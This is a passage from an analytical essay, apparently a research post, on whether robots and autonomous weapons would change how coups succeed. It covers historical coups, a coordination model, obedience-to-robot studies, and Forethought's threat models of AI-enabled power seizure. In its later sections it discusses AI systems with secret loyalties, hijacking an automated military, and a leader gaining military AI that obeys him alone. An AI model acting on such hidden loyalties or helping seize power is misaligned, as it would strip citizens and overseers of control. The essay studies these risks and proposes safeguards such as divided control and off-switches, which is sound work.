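Wagner was also only partly an outside force. The Russian state had funded it, as Putin admitted after the march, and its men had fought beside the regular army. One of its deputy commanders, Mikhail Mizintsev, had recently been a senior general, and Komin suggests his reputation may have helped Wagner take the Rostov headquarters without bloodshed. Denard could not have relied on such familiarity in Benin.

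### Where mercenaries differ from machines

Governments can bargain with mercenaries. Crisis Group notes that the deal with Wagner also offered places in the regular army to fighters who had stayed out of the mutiny, which gave them a reason not to join another. An amnesty or a job would not influence a robot. The person controlling it might accept an offer, but the government would first have to identify that person, whereas Prigozhin was publicly known to lead Wagner.

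Mercenaries can also give up. When wounded men began returning to the airport in Cotonou, others complained that their officers had led them badly, and soon they all left. Fear or lost faith in a commander would not make robots leave. But if a long fight encourages undecided units to join the defence, as it seems to have done in Benin, robots that kept attacking might only give more units time to join.

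Captured mercenaries can identify their commanders. The attackers left one man behind in Cotonou, a Guinean named Ba Alpha Oumarou. He testified that he had volunteered for military training with an association of Guinean exiles and had learned only two days before the attack that he was going to Benin. He identified his commander from photographs on identity papers in the name of Gilbert Bourgeaud, an alias of Denard's. A captured robot's records might identify its controller too, but plotters could have erased or falsified them.

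The biggest difference between mercenaries and an army's own robots may be where they come from. Hoare's and Mann's men had to cross borders, and officials caught them doing so. The robots would have no border to cross, and they would carry the army's markings, so onlookers could not dismiss them as foreigners as easily as people in Cotonou dismissed Denard's men. In this respect they would be more like Wagner. Some soldiers may have let its column through because they could not be sure it was acting against the president.

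## Whether a visibly robotic seizure would provoke resistance

In Cotonou, the sight of foreign attackers probably made some soldiers and civilians more willing to fight. Robots in the streets might have the same effect. People who recognised that the force consisted of machines might infer that few humans backed the plotters, expect others to resist, and therefore resist themselves.

People can stop at any of the four steps in this argument. If 80% of those who reached each step accepted it, only about 41% of people would accept all four. Total resistance could still be higher than that, because some people would oppose any coup. But the use of robots would add to resistance only among people who accepted all four steps.

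### From seeing robots to expecting resistance

Officers should easily recognise a robotic force, since they know what their own army's equipment looks like. Civilians may not find it unusual. Several Chinese cities have recently put humanoid robots on patrol (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and someone who walks past one every day might see nothing odd in six outside a ministry. People can also miss a robot altogether if they are busy. In McClurg's *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), participants played an attacker while a robot tried to distract them. In pilot sessions, they rarely noticed a robot that stayed five metres away, even when it had flashing lights and a siren.

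Civilians are also less able to infer from the use of robots that only a small faction is behind the coup, because they don't know how many people it takes to run a robot or whether the army normally uses robots as guards.

Even people who think the plotters are weak may not expect anyone to resist them. Hardly anyone on the ground tried to stop Wagner's march on Moscow, although no prominent commander had joined it. A colonel who sees robots might conclude that the plotters have few supporters and still expect every other colonel to wait.

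The army's silence could make officers more hopeful about resisting. In Niger, the army command announced that it would not fight, so any garrison that resisted after that would have been defying its own superiors. If the command says nothing while robots hold the palace, a colonel who resists is not defying his superiors, and other colonels know this. This opportunity may not last, because if the command is still silent the next day, it will appear to have accepted the coup.

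Civilians depend less on what commanders say, because they can see from a crowd that other people are resisting. But the first to arrive face the robots nearly alone.

### What resisting costs

The joining threshold for a coup, k/(b + k), also works for resistance, with b as the gain if the resistance wins and k as the loss if it fails. Resisting soldiers may also mean hurting them, which has a cost m whichever side wins. If p is the chance that the resistance wins, resisting beats staying at home only if

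p > (k + m)/(b + k).

With b = 3, k = 3 and m = 1, a person needs a 67% chance of winning to resist. Destroying a machine kills nobody, so m drops to zero against robots and the threshold falls to 50%. But robots may be more dangerous to resist than soldiers. If they doubled k to 6, the threshold would return to 67%.

Using robots in place of soldiers lowers m mostly for officers. The officers Singh interviewed in Ghana dreaded a firefight within their own army, and ordering their men to shoot at robots would not start one unless soldiers were standing among the robots. For an unarmed civilian in a square, m was already close to zero because she was not going to kill anyone.

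Plotters may also retaliate less against a crowd for a lost machine than for a dead soldier. Teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed this pattern, but they were responding to a foreign state.

Robots also affect protesters' chance of winning. In Moscow in August 1991, protesters gave soldiers food and leaflets and argued with them. Zunes (2017) writes in *Civil Resistance Against Coups* that entire units changed sides, which is more than other accounts support. But the plotters did come to doubt that their troops would shoot, and a crowd can't create that doubt by talking to robots, which also don't get tired or want to go home.

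*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about governments already in power. Security forces can limit a government by refusing orders, overthrowing it, or standing by while others do so. Automating those forces weakens these limits, and AI might also let a government predict unrest and shut it down early. Plotters would probably have less than this on their first night. They might control forty robots but not the surveillance system needed to detect where the next crowd is forming.

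A crowd that destroyed a robot on live television would show the country that resistance was possible, much as the crowd that broke into CNN Türk did in 2016. If the robots opened fire first, viewers would learn how dangerous resisting was.

### Officers who fear replacement

An officer who watches robots take the capital may resist because he fears the new government will stop paying soldiers. Civilians don't have this motive, at least not so directly. The plotters could promise that every officer will keep his job, but officers might doubt the promise because the plotters had just taken power without the army's help.

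Fear of replacement is a weaker motive for resisting than it looks, because an officer also keeps his job if his colleagues defeat the coup while he stays in barracks. It makes him hope that somebody resists, but gives him a reason to join them only to the extent that his joining makes the coup more likely to fail.

Suppose that replacement would cost him r, and that by joining he raises the resistance's chance of winning by q, to p. Fear of replacement then adds qr to the value of resisting, and against robots his threshold becomes

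p > (k − qr)/(b + k).

Suppose b, k and r are all 3. A commander whose battalion adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning then needs a 40% chance of winning to resist, instead of 50%, while a lieutenant who adds 0.1 points still needs almost 50%. The fear of losing their jobs should therefore influence a few important commanders much more than the officer corps as a whole.

There is little direct evidence that people in uniform resent robots. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,194 Chinese police officers about two kinds of humanoid robot, one for public relations and community policing and the other for surveillance, intelligence work and criminal investigations. The officers preferred the second kind, which would do more of the core work of policing. One might expect the opposite if they mainly feared for their jobs. Support was higher among officers who knew more about AI, had more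 training in it or felt that their organisation backed its use.

These officers were judging robots that would work for the police, and they might feel differently about robots that had just taken over the police headquarters. Some may also have given the answer they thought their superiors wanted. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that security forces dislike robots as such. An officer's resentment would probably depend on whether the robots seemed to be helping him or replacing him.

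### Algiers, April 1961

French conscripts helped defeat a coup in 1961 mainly by staying in their barracks. President Charles de Gaulle had announced negotiations to end French rule in Algeria. Zunes writes that on the night of 21 April, four generals used a regiment to take over government offices in Algiers. They arrested loyal generals, took control of the radio stations and newspapers, and planned to seize Paris next. About half a million French soldiers, more than half of France's armed forces, were in Algeria.

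De Gaulle broadcast an appeal for resistance, and loyalists in Algeria copied the speech and passed it among the soldiers. Most ordinary soldiers, who were largely conscripts, then ignored the plotters' orders to mobilise. In some regiments they set up committees outside the chain of command. Mid-level officers deliberately mislaid orders. Pilots flew more than half of the fighters and transport aircraft back to France, and unexplained mechanical failures kept others on the ground. The most senior officers appeared neutral throughout. By the evening of 25 April, the coup's leaders had fled.

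Civilians in France also resisted. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Anti-Coup* reports that ten million workers joined a one-hour general strike. The strike could not stop a tank in Algiers, but it showed soldiers in Algeria that they would not be welcome in Paris. Hundreds of people also went to French airfields to prepare vehicles that could block the runways.

The coordination theory explains part of this. A conscript who heard the appeal could assume that the men in the next bunks had heard it too, and disobeying is much safer when everyone does it. But many conscripts probably did not want to prolong the war in Algeria and would have stayed put whatever the others did.

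If the generals had commanded robots, there would have been no soldiers in the ranks to hear the appeal. The easiest way for a conscript to resist the coup was to do nothing, because the generals needed him to carry out orders. That would not have worked if robots had taken his place. People who wanted to stop the robots would have had to go out and confront them, at much greater risk.

Some of the resistance seen in Algiers would still be possible if robots replaced soldiers. The generals needed aircraft to reach Paris, and pilots could still have flown them away unless the aircraft were autonomous. Technicians can claim a robot is faulty as easily as they can a plane. But there would be far fewer pilots and technicians than conscripts, and each would find it harder to hide among colleagues who were also resisting.

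### Berlin, March 1920

A strike can work without soldiers changing their minds. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers, veterans and civilians led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin. The elected government fled and called on workers to strike. Up to 12 million did, according to Zunes, and Berlin's gas, water and electricity supplies collapsed. Bank officials refused to honour the plotters' cheques without an authorised signature, and The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace adds that no official would sign. Typists refused to type Kapp's proclamations, and the coup was over within days.

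Zunes reports that almost all of the German military either supported the Kapp Putsch or remained neutral. The plotters therefore had close to a military consensus and still lost, which is hard to explain if officers' expectations of one another decide the outcome. A defender of that theory could reply that neutral officers were waiting to see who would win and learned this from the strike, but even then they learned it from the actions of civilians.

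Robots would not have helped Kapp much. They could have kept strikers out of a power station, but Berlin would still have been dark unless the robots could also run it. Typists would matter less today, because software can write a proclamation and do much of a clerk's work, but electricians would be harder to replace.

Nothing in this case suggests that the look of the occupying force provoked the strike. The strikers faced human soldiers, and they had strong trade unions and a government telling everyone to stop work at the same time. In a country without such unions, people might be just as angry but have no way of knowing whether their neighbours would strike too.

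The political scientist Adam Roberts, whom Zunes quotes, argued in 1975 that Kapp and Maurice Challe, one of the generals in Algiers, both made the mistake of assuming that everyone would follow once they put themselves forward. When people did not, and their own forces abandoned them, they lost heart, so even token opposition from civilians could have a disproportionate effect. Plotters with robots could be just as disappointed in the public, but their forces would not abandon them, so token opposition would probably not be enough to stop them.

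### How often civilians defeat coups

The resistance in Berlin and Algiers is famous because it succeeded. Zunes describes *The Anti-Coup*, a 2003 monograph by Gene Sharp and Bruce Jenkins, as the first comprehensive study of the subject, but it examined only those two cases and Moscow in 1991. Sharp and Jenkins argued that occupying government buildings is not enough to control a state, which needs the cooperation of officials, local governments and the public. They may well be right, but three successes cannot show how often people withhold enough cooperation to affect the outcome.

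Zunes widened the sample to twelve cases, chosen in pairs to illustrate six scenarios. Resistance failed to reverse the coup in only one pair, Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. Zunes left out several other cases, including Spain in 1981 and Turkey in 2016, and acknowledges that elites were mainly responsible for reversing the coup in some of these. The twelve cases help explain how resistance can work, but because they were chosen as illustrations, they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

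For *When do civilians resist military coup attempts?* (2023), Aslan and Özkan searched existing coup datasets for every case of civilian resistance and found 19. If those datasets contained about as many attempts as the 457 in Powell and Thyne's dataset, civilians resisted roughly 4% of coup attempts. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace also describes vigorous resistance as rare compared with acquiescence, and attributes this to a lack of planning. Robots would have to change people's behaviour a great deal to make resistance the normal response.

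Even a complete list of cases would not show how much difference resistance makes. About half of all coup attempts fail, so nine or ten of the 19 would probably have failed even if resistance had no effect. Civilians may also be more willing to resist when a coup already looks weak. A fair test would compare coups that looked equally strong in their first hours but differed in whether civilians resisted.

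Zunes disagrees with Singh's view that street protest rarely decides the outcome of a coup. He argues that even if elites make the decisions, the public may affect what they decide. The two positions are compatible if protest affects coups by changing what officers are willing to do, or what they expect other officers to do.

In April 1987, Argentine officers facing trial for crimes under the former dictatorship rebelled at several bases, and troops refused orders to suppress them. The rebels never said that they wanted to overthrow the government, so this may not have been a coup attempt. About 500 unarmed civilians gathered outside a base in Córdoba, where the rebels positioned a tank to intimidate them. The crowd marched in anyway, and 80 officers surrendered. The civilians succeeded only because nobody inside the tank was willing to fire. They could not have counted on a robotic tank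 to hold its fire.

The 1992 protests in Thailand suggest that resistance can sometimes continue after government forces shoot at protesters. By the third week of May, more than half a million people had gathered in Bangkok to oppose General Suchinda Kraprayoon, a prime minister chosen by the military, and the government's forces shot into crowds. According to Zunes, the shooting increased calls for the junta to go. People withdrew money from banks that the military controlled, taxi drivers refused to carry soldiers, and much of the business sector joined the campaign. Suchinda resigned within days.

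A government whose robots always fired when ordered could still be vulnerable to this kind of pressure. But the Thai protests came more than a year after the military took power in a coup, so its opponents had had time to organise. The king also intervened on television. Thailand is therefore better evidence about governing after a coup than about the seizure of power itself.

### Would people obey a robot?

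Experiments on obedience to robots mostly involve dull tasks. In the most recent, Konrad Maj and colleagues (2025) asked people to rename computer files while a human or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them. The supervisor urged on anyone who paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that 75% obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot. People also worked more slowly for the robot, averaging 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 for the human.

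Two older studies suggest different answers. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure tells participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and 20 from a robot. Obedience was very high in both groups, and Science in Poland reports that two people withdrew from each. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a gap as large as the 12 percentage points that Maj and colleagues later found.

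*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger gap. The researchers had 60 civilians, and then 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, practise spotting military vehicles in radar images. Whenever participants asked to stop, a coach told them to continue, up to four times. The researchers measured how long participants kept practising after first asking to stop.

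| Experiment | Task | With a human | With a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving supposed electric shocks | 18 of 20 stayed | 18 of 20 stayed |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice | 21.5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice | 27.6 minutes | 8 to 11 minutes |

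Of these participants, the cadets are the most like undecided officers. They obeyed the human coach for longer than the robots, by about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. They obeyed a robot about six feet tall for less time than a small modified vacuum cleaner (7.8 minutes versus 11.4). But the human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were probably in their first year, so some of the gap between her and the robots may reflect her seniority rather than her being human.

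None of these robots threatened anybody. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robot rolled into the room with a tablet and invited participants to fill in a 300-question form. The paper defines compliance as doing what someone asks while having the option to refuse. Someone ordered out of a square by an armed robot has no safe way to refuse. The experiments measure how much authority people grant a robot, but a gun can make people obey a robot even if they grant it no authority, so the results don't show whether a crowd would disperse.

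A study by Jois and Wagner, cited in McClurg's review of earlier work, is a little closer to the situation in a coup. People in the study were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and seemed not to accept that it had the authority to punish. If a crowd felt the same way, it might ignore a robot's order to disperse. Its resistance could then succeed or end in a massacre, depending on how the robot responded.

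McClurg's own experiment suggests that a robot can hinder people who do not intend to obey it. The study assigned 150 male participants, all playing a school shooter in virtual reality, to face different robots or none. A robot that raced into the attacker's path with lights, a siren and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Adding only lights and a siren to the robot made no significant difference, but adding smoke did, presumably because participants could not see through it. The participants were in no danger, so the experiment did not test how fear would have affected them.

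### Police robots and drones

Public reactions to police machines seem to depend on who uses them and for what. Schwabe (2024) ran a field trial of police drones with 52 participants, whose worries went beyond privacy and falling aircraft. An important factor in their acceptance of the drones was whether they thought the police were using them justly. *A Drone by Any Other Name* (PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues, 2018), an American study, similarly found that support for drones varied with their purpose and with how trustworthy the user seemed, but not with what the researchers called them.

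On this evidence, robots outside a palace would not provoke people simply by being robots. Citizens who thought the coup unjust would have another reason to object, but those who hated the president might cheer the robots, as crowds have cheered soldiers after popular coups. People who object in an interview also would not necessarily stand in front of an armed machine.

Robots with cameras might deter people even without firing. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) tested a mild form of this in a survey experiment with about 5,000 participants in Kazakhstan. Reminding people of government surveillance made them about three percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. A robot filming everyone who enters a square is a much stronger reminder than a sentence in a questionnaire, and entering the square is much riskier than answering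 a question. The cameras would also discourage people who were not afraid themselves but expected others to be kept at home.

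## When machines could win without the army's support

Undecided officers matter in a coup because the plotters need them to help, or at least not to fight. Plotters whose machines could defeat every unit that might resist would need neither. Fighting strength would then decide the outcome, and an officer's guesses about what his colleagues would do would no longer affect it. The number of people who had agreed to send the robots wouldn't matter either, because onlookers would only need to know whether the robots could win.

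### An army that nobody has to persuade

In a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case that machines could win a coup without the army's support. They observe that staging a coup today requires convincing human soldiers to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could remove both protections, and one person might then carry out a coup without any human support.

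Besides hacking, secret loyalties and machines that put one leader's orders above the law, the report considers a small group secretly building its own force. Today anyone raising a private army needs many people and a lot of time, so others would notice. AI that could design and manufacture weapons without human workers might remove that obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that even a group outside the state could build an automated military from scratch.

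Davidson discussed the report in August 2025 in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. He found Singh's theory "fairly compelling" as an account of coups by human soldiers. He explained that a tenth of an army can defeat a government that most of the other officers prefer if those officers don't know how many others share their preference. He then imagined an army of machines in which 10% were secretly loyal to the plotters, and said they would be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

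The coup in this example succeeds mainly because the 90% do nothing. Human officers often do nothing during a coup too, but because of what they expect of one another, and a king or a general on television can change their minds. Machines trained to stand aside would keep standing aside whatever anyone broadcast. Similarly, machines trained to resist an unlawful seizure of power would resist however hopeless it looked, like the loyalists who arrested Ghana's plotters in 1967. The outcome would depend on how engineers and officials had decided to train the machines long before the coup. That decision is hard to get right because the authorities may disagree during a crisis about which orders are lawful.

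Forethought's evidence that a small force can be enough comes from human coups. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Neither group could have defeated an army, but both won because other units did not fight. Forethought lists fear of bloodshed, confusion and the perception of popular support among the reasons units stay out.

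Sixty robots might not have the same effect. If officers thought an isolated faction had sent them, some might resist, and the plotters would need enough machines to win the fight. The soldiers in these precedents succeeded by obtaining the army's consent, so the precedents do not show that a few machines could succeed without it.

### Machines in the global game

Adding machines to the global game shows how many the plotters would need. Baker and colleagues' model contains none, so the extension here is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the two quantities it adds. Let r be the share of officers whose contribution the machines can replace. Let d be the extra share that the plotters must win over because their use of machines hardens opposition. (Both letters have new meanings here.)

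Plotters who would otherwise need a share θ of the officers now need θ − r + d. Without machines, and with officers' errors close to zero, the government falls if θ is below b/(1 + b), where b is the gain from joining a successful coup relative to the loss from joining a failed one. With machines, it falls if

θ < b/(1 + b) + r − d.

The machines win without any officers joining if

θ < r − d.

The table sets b to 1, so gain and loss are equal. Its last two columns refer to the share of officers the plotters would need without machines.

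| Share of officers the machines replace (r) | Extra opposition (d) | Government falls if the share needed is below | Machines alone are enough if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | – |
| 30% | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | Never |
| 80% | 10% | 120% | 70% |

If toppling a government takes 60% of its officers, a coup without machines fails, because 60% is above the 50% threshold and the officers stay out. With the machines in the second row, the plotters need only 40% of the officers, so the officers all join and the government falls. The machines supplied less than a third of the force, and the coup succeeded mainly because they changed what officers expected of one another, as soldiers do in Singh's theory.

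Whenever d is larger than r, as in the third row, the plotters would have done better without machines. A government that falls once 45% of its officers turn against it would have fallen to an ordinary coup but survives this one. If people object to any use of machines, ten robots might provoke about as much opposition as a thousand, and a small robot force would then be the most likely to backfire.

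Even the machines in the last row, which replace 80% of the officers, cannot beat every government alone. In a country where the plotters would normally need 90% of the officers, they would still need 20%. (The 120% in that row means that the plotters could also topple some governments that would survive an ordinary coup even if every officer joined it.)

The range of governments for which expectations matter is also just as wide with machines as without them. In the second row, it runs from 20% to 120% instead of from 0 to 100%. The battle objection is therefore right about governments weak enough for the machines to defeat alone, but officers facing a government within that range still have to guess what other officers will do.

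The plotters' machines might also make joining less attractive. Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, and officers who foresaw this would expect to gain less from helping. If b fell from 1 to 0.5, b/(1 + b) would fall from 50% to 33%, and the threshold in the second row would fall from 70% to 53%. The plotters would lose nearly all of the advantage the machines had given them.

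The formula leaves out the main effect of a robotic display, which is what it reveals about support. Officers in this version of the model already know the government's strength almost exactly, so the machines can't change their estimate. Real officers might conclude from the absence of soldiers that few colleagues backed the coup. Counting this reaction as part of d accounts for it only roughly.

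### How large r might be in late 2026

Ground robots already carry supplies and take part in assaults in Ukraine, and some weapons need little human direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reports to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. It also cites a Ukrainian commander's statement that his side already carried out fully robotic operations without human intervention.

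These achievements don't necessarily make r large, because r includes only the strength that the plotters would keep if the officers and operators refused to help. A drone that needs a willing pilot adds nothing to r, however deadly it is, because the plotters still have to win over the pilot. If one operator can run 40 robots, the plotters no longer need the other 39 operators, and r grows. Automation therefore matters more than the number of machines. The number of missions robots complete doesn't show how many people the robots still need.

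The size of r also depends on the army the machines would face. Denard took the Comoran capital in 1995 with 33 other men, so a few dozen capable robots might replace much of the force a coup would need in a country that small. They would make little difference in Turkey or South Korea. For a faction inside a large army, r is probably still small in late 2026, but it could rise quickly. Forethought's scenarios involve AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Forethought said many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

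In a 2016 reply to Roff's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a reader suggested that, even without replacing every soldier, autonomous weapons could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs to survive. Plotters with a moderate r would similarly need fewer officers, but they would still need some.

### When both sides have machines

The government may have machines too. If they replace a share g of the officers who would otherwise have to defend it, the threshold becomes b/(1 + b) + r − g − d. If b is 1, r and g are both 30% and d is 10%, the government falls only if the plotters would normally need less than 40% of the officers. The two sides' machines cancel out here, but the opposition that the plotters' machines provoke still lowers the threshold by 10 percentage points.

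Sterbenz and Trager likewise expect autonomous weapons to matter much less between equal states than between unequal ones. A country where one faction controls all the machines resembles the unequal case, while a country where several armed services have their own resembles the equal case.

Who gets the machines matters even more if one side can take the other's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated force can give the attacker control of it as well as depriving the victim. In the formula, if machines worth 10% change sides, g falls by 10 points and r rises by 10, so the threshold rises by 20, compared with only 10 if the machines are disabled. A government that relied heavily on machines with a shared weakness might therefore be less secure than one with fewer machines.

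Davidson gave several reasons why capturing a whole automated army would be hard. He said it was a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. A real force would probably have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it might be very difficult to make them all secretly obey the same master. The armed forces also look for foreign sabotage, and their contractors might notice flaws in the designs. If a rival company's AI ran half the army, a company trying to seize power could not be confident of winning.

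That last protection depends on having more than one supplier. Davidson thinks that one, two or three companies may end up with by far the most capable AI, and if a single company's systems designed all the weapons, there would be no rival half. To address this, Forethought proposes dividing control of the machines. High-ranking officers could command large groups only through human subordinates, or large groups could need several people's approval before acting. Forethought also suggests remote off-switches that do not rely on the AI's own judgement. Such rules reduce the r that any one faction can obtain, and they again require the cooperation of people who can refuse.

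Earlier military machines may have deterred coups. Choulis and colleagues found that more mechanised armies were less likely to attempt them, and they attribute this to the greater losses a coup attempt could involve. In the global game, doubling the loss from a failed coup while the gain stays the same lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%. Newer machines could deter plotters in the same way if they make a fight between units more destructive. But a plotter who sends robots may have much less to fear from a fight than one who sends tanks, whose crews risk dying.

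### Taking a capital and holding a country

Even if machines won the coup on the first night, the plotters would still have to run the country. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. He explained that soldiers are part of that society, and that the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refused to cooperate.

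*Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which its soldiers and police come. A conscript, for example, may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include his cousin. Replacing soldiers and police with robots would immediately remove this restraint, because robots have no relatives to protect.

The plotters' other needs are harder to meet with weapons. Kapp held Berlin in 1920 but could not get electricity or cash. A force that can defeat every garrison has a very large r for fighting, but its r for running power stations, hospitals and tax offices may be close to zero. Forethought expects AI workers to fill these roles eventually, which might make strikes ineffective. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once manufacturers mass-produce them. But cheap robot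 electricians would help the plotters only if large numbers of them already existed and the plotters controlled them.

Until then, a machine-led government would need many people to keep working for it. They would have their own coordination problem, since a mass strike can bring down a government but a clerk who stays at home alone loses her job. The plotters' victory over the army would influence what these people expected, but it would not guarantee that they kept working, as the strikers in Berlin showed.

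### Beliefs about whether the machines will win

Commanders will give up without a fight only if they believe the machines will win. In the example of the government that falls only if 60% of its officers turn against it, r is 30% and d is 10%. If the officers all think the machines can replace only 10% of them, they calculate that the plotters still need 60%, so they stay out and the coup fails. It would have succeeded if they had known the machines' real strength. If officers instead overestimated the machines, they might all join the coup, which could bring down a government that the machines could never have beaten.

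Such mistakes are likely in the first robotic coup. Officers know roughly what a tank battalion can do, but nobody has seen robots seize a capital, and even the plotters may not know how the machines will perform among civilians and parked cars. The first clash would therefore publicly show how well the robots fight. If a garrison held them off for an hour on live television, other commanders would all lower their estimates of the robots at the same time, much as the long firefight in Cotonou encouraged other units to join in.

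A force of machines may also be able to defeat any single unit but not all of them together. Suppose ten garrisons are loyal, and the machines can beat any three at once but would lose to four. Each commander should then resist only if he expects at least three others to do the same. If they all expect one another to give up, the machines win without fighting, even though the garrisons together could beat them. The defenders would have lost because they failed to coordinate, though to outsiders it would look like a victory for superior weapons.

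Commanders' expectations about one another would stop mattering only if the machines could beat all ten together and those ten included everyone who might resist. A commander who knew this would have no reason to ask what the others would do. Some might fight before they learned how strong the machines were, but the machines would still win.

### A leader whom officers already obey

A president who wants to escape the limits on his power may need neither a robot army nor a display of troops, because officers already follow his orders and each can assume that the others will too. He can ignore one court ruling or dismiss one independent official at a time, instead of having to create a new consensus in one night. At each step, most people only need to keep doing their jobs. Such a gradual self-coup could concentrate power as thoroughly as a coup.

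When a sitting leader tries to keep power, his opponents are the ones who have to coordinate. Suppose that refusals by 15% of officers would be enough to stop him, and that an officer who refuses and fails loses four times as much as he would gain from success. In the simple global game, officers refuse together if the share needed is below b/(b + k), where b is the gain from success and k is the loss from failure. Here that threshold is 20%, so they stop him. Now suppose machines can do the work of 10% of the officers. His opponents then need 25%, so they all obey. The sitting leader needs only enough machines to make refusal seem pointless, while outside plotters with the same machines would usually still need a large part of the army.

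Davidson described how an American president might obtain such machines. During a confrontation with China, the president could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, as the armed forces' drones always have. Critics would point out that the machines could be used for a coup, but a president with enough supporters might get his way. Davidson thinks this would violate the US Constitution's clear intention to limit presidential control of the military, but he is not confident that its text forbids it.

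Once he had the machines, the president would probably use as little force as possible so that people would keep seeing his rule as legitimate. He might order drones to clear a protest when soldiers would have refused. As more of his orders went unopposed, people would gradually realise that nobody could stop him. They would not have to wonder whose side these machines were on, as they would with the robots outside the palace.

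An obedient army can still fail a leader who asks too much of it, as President Yoon's did in Seoul. His sudden declaration of martial law gave soldiers, lawmakers and the public one obvious moment to resist. A slower takeover might never give them such a moment, but it would give opponents more time to organise, and elections and courts more time to work.

Automation would remove this kind of human reluctance first. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. It adds that AI companies often cannot monitor how governments use their systems, because contracts may forbid them to keep any data, and that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do so. Someone watching the streets for signs of such a takeover might therefore see nothing unusual,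 and would learn more from the contracts and command rules for military AI, including whose approval an order requires.
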